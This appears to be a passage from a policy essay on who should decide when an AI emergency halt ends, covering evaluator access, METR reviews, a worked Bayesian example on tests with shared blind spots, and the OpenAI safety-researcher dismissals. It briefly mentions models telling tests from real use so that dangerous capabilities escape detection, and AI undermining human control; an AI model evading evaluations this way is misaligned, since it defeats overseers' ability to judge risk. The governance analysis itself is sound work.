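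OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after OpenAI's proposal. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone would miss improvements made at that stage.

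A better measure would show more reliably when a model had reached a limit, but it would not settle who decides whether a company may go beyond it. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss does not measure this ability, since a model may predict text very well while its developers understand little about its behaviour. If no outsider judges whether a company has reached the milestone, a company that wants to release a more powerful model will also decide whether it is ready.

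OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a reason not to let one authority control all AI development, but companies could compete and still submit their safeguards to an outside reviewer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give outsiders a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. It proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Amodei also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators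 and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That leaves the company to judge whether its own work is safe enough to continue. The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, but these tasks do not include deciding when it may speed up.

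Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects that Amodei is asking the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent if they worked beside much better-paid Anthropic employees and could hope to join them. He thinks they would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain the energy company Enron. The November outline for legislation partly addresses his objection, since a law could make the evaluators compulsory, but Congress has not passed one.

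A review at Anthropic that autumn gives some support to Karpf's criticism. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers advance faster. That is a serious reason for removing it, because publishing it might have increased the danger.

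METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed which important evidence was missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one. The British judges who reviewed detentions after 2001 also relied on evidence the public could not see, but they could cancel a detention certificate, while METR could only publish its view.

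## Who could rule that an AI emergency has ended

The scientists who advised WHO on COVID-19 could count deaths and hospital patients, but a reviewer deciding whether an AI emergency was over would have to judge a forecast of what future AI systems might do. Most of the evidence would belong to AI companies or to the government enforcing the restrictions, and no existing body has both the access to check it and the authority to end the emergency.

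### Why the danger is hard to measure

If a government halts the training of more powerful models, the reviewer can learn little from a year without serious incidents, because such a year is likely whether the danger was exaggerated or the halt is working. Progress in controlling AI systems or defending against them would be better evidence that the emergency has ended, but a halt also slows that progress, because researchers can study only the models that already exist.

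The methods for measuring the danger are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because their safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If a law ended a halt once AI was "safe", the reviewer would have to decide how to test for safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

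Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. These risks are reversed when a government decides whether to lift restrictions, because lifting them early may leave society exposed and waiting for proof of safety may entrench the restrictions.

AI companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders who see it do not always agree with them. A review by METR (May 2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR reviewed the next report in November, after seeing much more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks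 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same kind of dispute could arise over a rule that ended an emergency when models fell below some threshold.

A government enforcing a halt would have its own evidence, such as intelligence about secret projects abroad. A company that wanted to resume training could not answer that evidence, just as the British detainees could not answer the closed material against them. Both sides would also have reasons to withhold some evidence from a reviewer.

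### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a reviewer might need. Let *p* be the chance that the danger persists, *D* the harm from lifting the restrictions too early, and *W* the harm from keeping them needlessly for one more period.

Lifting the restrictions has an expected loss of *pD*, because the loss occurs only if the danger persists. Keeping them for another period has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, because the period is wasted only if the danger has gone. Lifting is therefore the better choice when

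*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If *D* is 99 times *W*, the reviewer should lift the restrictions only if the chance that the danger persists is below 1 per cent.

Suppose the reviewer starts by giving a system a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and has a test that catches a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time and never fails a safe one. Out of 100 such systems, 50 would be dangerous. All 50 safe systems pass the test, and so do 10 of the dangerous ones, so a system that passes has a 10 in 60 chance of being dangerous. A second test catches 8 of those 10, which leaves 2 dangerous systems among 52.

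| Clean tests | *p* if each test can catch what the others missed | *p* if all the tests share the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Two | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Three | 0.8% | 16.7% |

Three clean tests are enough in the middle column. In the last column no number of tests is enough, because the 10 dangerous systems that passed the first test also pass every later one. Even if only 5 of the 10 were in the blind spot, *p* could never fall below 9.1 per cent. To get *p* under the 1 per cent bar, the reviewer would have to be confident that every test misses no more than about one dangerous system in a hundred. Adding a different kind of test would therefore be more useful than repeating the same one.

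The starting estimate also matters. A reviewer who began at 90 per cent would need five clean tests to fall below the threshold, so two honest reviewers could disagree about lifting the restrictions after seeing the same three results.

The rule has a flaw that could make an emergency permanent. Under it, the reviewer compares lifting the restrictions now with waiting one more period, which makes sense if the reviewer might learn something by waiting. If *p* is stuck at 16.7 per cent because of a blind spot, the reviewer will learn nothing by waiting, and should compare lifting now with keeping the restrictions for all future periods. Lifting now has an expected loss of 16.5*W*. Twenty more six-month periods would have an expected loss of 16.7*W* from needless restrictions, so after ten years the restrictions would have done more expected harm than they were meant to prevent. A reviewer who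 considered only the next six months would still renew them every time.

### Who should set the costs

The values of *D* and *W* can determine the outcome before anyone tests a model. If lifting restrictions too early does four times as much harm as a needless period of restrictions, the bar is 20 per cent and one clean test is enough. If it does 999 times as much harm, the bar is 0.1 per cent and the reviewer needs five clean tests.

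Experts can estimate parts of these harms, such as how long a halt would delay new medicines or how much income it would destroy. But they have no special authority to decide how many years of delay are worth a given reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, or how much weight to give to people not yet born. AI companies lose money during a halt, so they have a reason to exaggerate *W*, and an agency that exists to enforce the halt has a reason to exaggerate *D*.

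How much risk to accept is a political choice, so an elected body should make it, preferably before the test results arrive. Otherwise a government that disliked the results could change the limit. Legislators need to say roughly how much risk they would accept, though they don't need to agree on exact numbers. If they treat human extinction as an infinite loss, the acceptable risk falls to zero and no evidence could end the restrictions.

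A standard set by one country does not resolve the question for others. If that country lifted its restrictions too early, people elsewhere would also suffer the catastrophe, but they would have no vote on *D*.

### Six kinds of reviewer

The table applies the six features of a review to each candidate as it stands today, except for the treaty agency, which exists only in MIRI's draft.

| Candidate | Who appoints it | Who starts a review, and when | Evidence | Standard | Effect |
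|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National courts | Varies by country | Usually someone the measures harm, at any time | What the parties and witnesses produce | Usually deferential about the danger | Binding |
| International scientific panels | Governments nominate many of the experts | The panel, on its own timetable | Mainly existing research | None for ending an emergency | Advice |
| Government AI safety institutes | The government | The government or the institute | Its own tests, and what companies share | None for ending an emergency | Advice |
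| Treaty agency | Member states | The agency, at any time | Its own monitoring and tests | Its view of what is safe | Binding once the council agrees |
| Private evaluators | They appoint themselves, but companies choose whom to admit | Evaluator and company, by agreement | What the company lets them see | Their own | A public report |
| Legislatures | Voters | Members, or a renewal deadline | Government and expert testimony | Political judgement | Binding |

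National courts have the most experience of reviewing emergencies. They can make both sides produce evidence and let them question each other's witnesses, and they have to give reasons. Colombia's Constitutional Court could draw on expert evidence about Petro's budget, but budgets have published accounts and an established science behind them. A judge weighing rival forecasts about AI would probably defer to the government, as British judges did over al-Qaeda, or call the question political, as the American judge did over the border wall.

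Access to the courts would also be lopsided. A company barred from training its next model could easily show that the halt harmed it, and could afford to sue. Someone who feared a catastrophe if the halt ended would find it much harder to show a personal injury. Most plaintiffs would therefore ask judges to lift restrictions, and few would ask them to restore ones the government had lifted too soon.

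### Scientific panels and government institutes

International panels can offer broad expertise and editorial independence. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations. The writers had full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the report but could not dictate changes.

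The report's experts could not rule on an emergency in their present form. They synthesise existing research, but the most important evidence about a halt might be data that companies had never published. They also make no specific policy recommendations, and the first two editions of the report came out thirteen months apart. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio and colleagues list among the bodies that consider broader concerns. Countries that distrust the leading AI powers might accept a UN panel more readily, but it would also need a right to see companies' data before it could judge whether the danger had passed.

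Governments have begun to build institutions for AI governance, but none of these institutions could end an emergency. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but that the separate AI summit series still relies on informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat. A panel that had to report every six months during an emergency would need permanent staff.

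Government AI safety institutes have the technical staff to review an AI emergency. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models and helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. An institute can also handle secret intelligence. But the UK institute is part of a government department, so if ministers had ordered an emergency halt, their own officials would be reviewing it. Parliament could make the institute independent by giving its head a fixed term and requiring it to publish its findings.

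Emergency planning can also leave the assessment to the companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since 2025. Guidelines issued that year call for AI providers to assess their own responses after an emergency. These assessments could help a reviewer, but a provider has an interest in finding that it responded well.

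### A treaty agency

A treaty agency could inspect data centres in several countries, which no national body can do. A government that ended its own halt would want to know whether its rivals were still keeping theirs. An agency like the one MIRI proposes would also run its own tests on existing models, so it would not have to rely entirely on the companies' results.

The agency that decided whether the emergency had ended would also enforce the restrictions. Its budget and its inspectors' jobs would depend on the danger continuing. Its staff would get most of the blame if a catastrophe followed a decision to lift the halt, but none for medicines delayed by a needless halt. Even honest staff could be too quick to conclude that the danger continued. The states on the agency's council would have interests too. A country might vote to keep the halt if its companies were behind, or to lift it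 if they were ahead. A treaty could reduce the agency's conflict of interest by having a separate panel, with full access to the agency's data, report on whether the danger had passed.

### Private evaluators

METR and similar organisations have the technical skill to assess advanced models, and METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's.

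The companies nevertheless set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Redactions also mattered little in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more of METR's October review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator may not know at the start how much a company will redact.

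OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its agreement in unusual detail:

- Its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
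- OpenAI must approve the staff members who take part.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that the company uses only internally.
- Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

These terms could allow a useful study of OpenAI's tests, but they would not suit a ruling on an emergency, because the most dangerous model might be one the company had not released, and the public would learn nothing about it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

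In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

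### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn shows how much evaluators depend on the employees they talk to. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the July attack Sanders cited, which targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

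*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he replied. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them. Balesni had talked to senior leaders about work with other companies and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

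OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its commitment to safety.

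OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, especially if those secrets could help someone build a dangerous system. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. The first did not happen, since METR was among the four organisations OpenAI announced in November. The auditors' access was narrower than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals caused this.

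An evaluator learns much of what it knows from a company's employees, and the company decides what they may say and whether they keep their jobs. If the limits are unclear, cautious employees will say less. A reviewer with the power to end an emergency would need a legal right to interview staff and obtain documents, and the law would have to protect employees who answered the reviewer's questions. The law could also address the company's legitimate concern about trade secrets by punishing any of the reviewer's staff who leaked them.

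Even then, a reviewer would struggle to stay independent, because few people have the necessary skills and they often change employers. Wang led a team at the British institute before returning to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Such moves are normal in a small field, and OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A permanent reviewer that paid competitive salaries could ask for longer cooling-off periods.

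### Legislatures and citizens' assemblies

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk a country should accept, and under most constitutions it can end emergency powers. But legislatures have a poor record of judging whether a danger persists, as the French and American emergencies showed. AI companies could also spend heavily to influence the vote.

A citizens' assembly might be harder to lobby, because its members do not need campaign donations or a party's approval. The organisers choose ordinary people at random, usually adjusting the selection to resemble the population, and pay them to hear experts and deliberate. The Statement on Superintelligence demands "strong public buy-in". An assembly could provide better evidence of that than a poll, because its members would have heard the arguments against their first opinion.

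But an assembly takes months to organise, and whoever picks the experts and writes the question can influence the answer. Voters also cannot remove its members for being wrong. An assembly would be more useful for advising the legislature on *D* and *W* before an emergency than for deciding during one whether a particular model was safe.

### One judge or a divided decision

Giving the whole decision to one reviewer would make it clear to the public whom to hold responsible, and the reviewer could act quickly if new evidence appeared. But the reviewer would have to assess the science, interpret the law and choose an acceptable risk, and no candidate is good at all of these. The power holder would also need to capture or intimidate only one body. In Turkey, the government's arrests of judges may have been enough to discourage other judges from questioning its measures.

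The alternative is to divide the work according to what each body does well:

1. Before any emergency, the legislature sets the level of risk it will accept, with advice from a citizens' assembly.
2. During an emergency, a panel of experts with a legal right to companies' and the government's evidence reports at fixed intervals. It estimates the chance that the danger persists, explains what its tests might all have missed, and publishes any dissents.
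3. A court checks that the government appointed the experts properly, that they received the evidence they asked for, and that the report answers the question in the law.
4. The legislature votes on whether to continue the powers.
5. If it has not voted to continue them by the deadline, they lapse.

The court's task is manageable because judges would not have to predict what an AI system might do. If a company refused to hand over test results, the court could order it to do so. The experts would not have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and legislators would not have to assess the tests themselves. Unlike the members of WHO's committee, the experts would not owe their seats to the official they advised. The deadline would be stricter than the Newton Committee's, which both Houses of Parliament met by holding a debate.

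In the worked example, the experts might report after two clean tests that *p* was 3.8 per cent. The legislature had set the threshold at 1 per cent, so it would have a good reason to continue the halt. Six months later, after a third clean test of a different kind, the experts would report 0.8 per cent. Legislators could still vote to continue the halt, but they would have to explain why they no longer accepted a level of risk they had accepted in advance.

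Dividing the decision can also dilute responsibility, as it did in France when legislators relied on the Conseil d'État and the Conseil d'État relied on the government. The experts could make the same mistake by taking companies' results on trust. A legislature might treat the court's approval of the procedure as proof that the danger was real. The law could require the court to state that it had not considered whether the danger was real, and the experts to identify which results they had reproduced.

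### When a lapse could be irreversible

Letting powers lapse by default makes sense for most emergencies because the government can correct a mistake. If powers over terrorism lapse too early and an attack follows, ministers can declare a new emergency the next day. The attack may kill many people, but the state survives to respond. With superintelligence, the government might have no chance to correct the mistake. During a lapse of a few weeks, a company could finish training a system that nobody could control, or someone could publish a dangerous model whose copies the government could not recall, even if it later restored the powers.

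A legislature might also miss the deadline to renew the halt for reasons that have nothing to do with the danger, such as a government shutdown, a budget dispute or a minority's delaying tactics. If it has decided that even a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high, it makes little sense for the halt to end because members failed to vote. This supports MIRI's choice to keep its training limits in place until somebody votes to raise them.

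Reversing the default, so that the powers continue unless somebody ends them, is also dangerous because a power holder who wants to keep them needs only to prevent a decision. American presidents can do this with the support of a third of one house of Congress. Any government could also claim that the harm would be irreversible, and the claim would be harder to refute when there was less evidence. Extraordinary powers can themselves do irreversible harm. A government that had shut down every private AI project, controlled the remaining chips and could search any data centre might use its advantage to make sure that it never lost an election.

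A better arrangement would set different defaults for different powers. The legislature could put a narrow ban on training the most dangerous systems into ordinary law, where it would stay until a vote changed it. The broader powers, such as seizing chips, searching premises without a warrant or keeping the evidence secret, would lapse unless the legislature renewed them. A missed vote would then end the powers most open to abuse without allowing anyone to build superintelligence.

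This works only if the ban can be enforced without the powers that lapse. If inspectors needed warrantless searches to find a secret training run, letting those searches lapse would weaken the ban. The legislature could instead give inspectors a permanent power to search data centres with a judge's warrant. It would also have to keep the ban narrow, because France's experience after 2017 shows how easily emergency powers become permanent once they are in ordinary law. The experts should therefore report on the ban every year, and the legislature should have to vote on whether to keep it, though the ban would stay in force if no vote took place.
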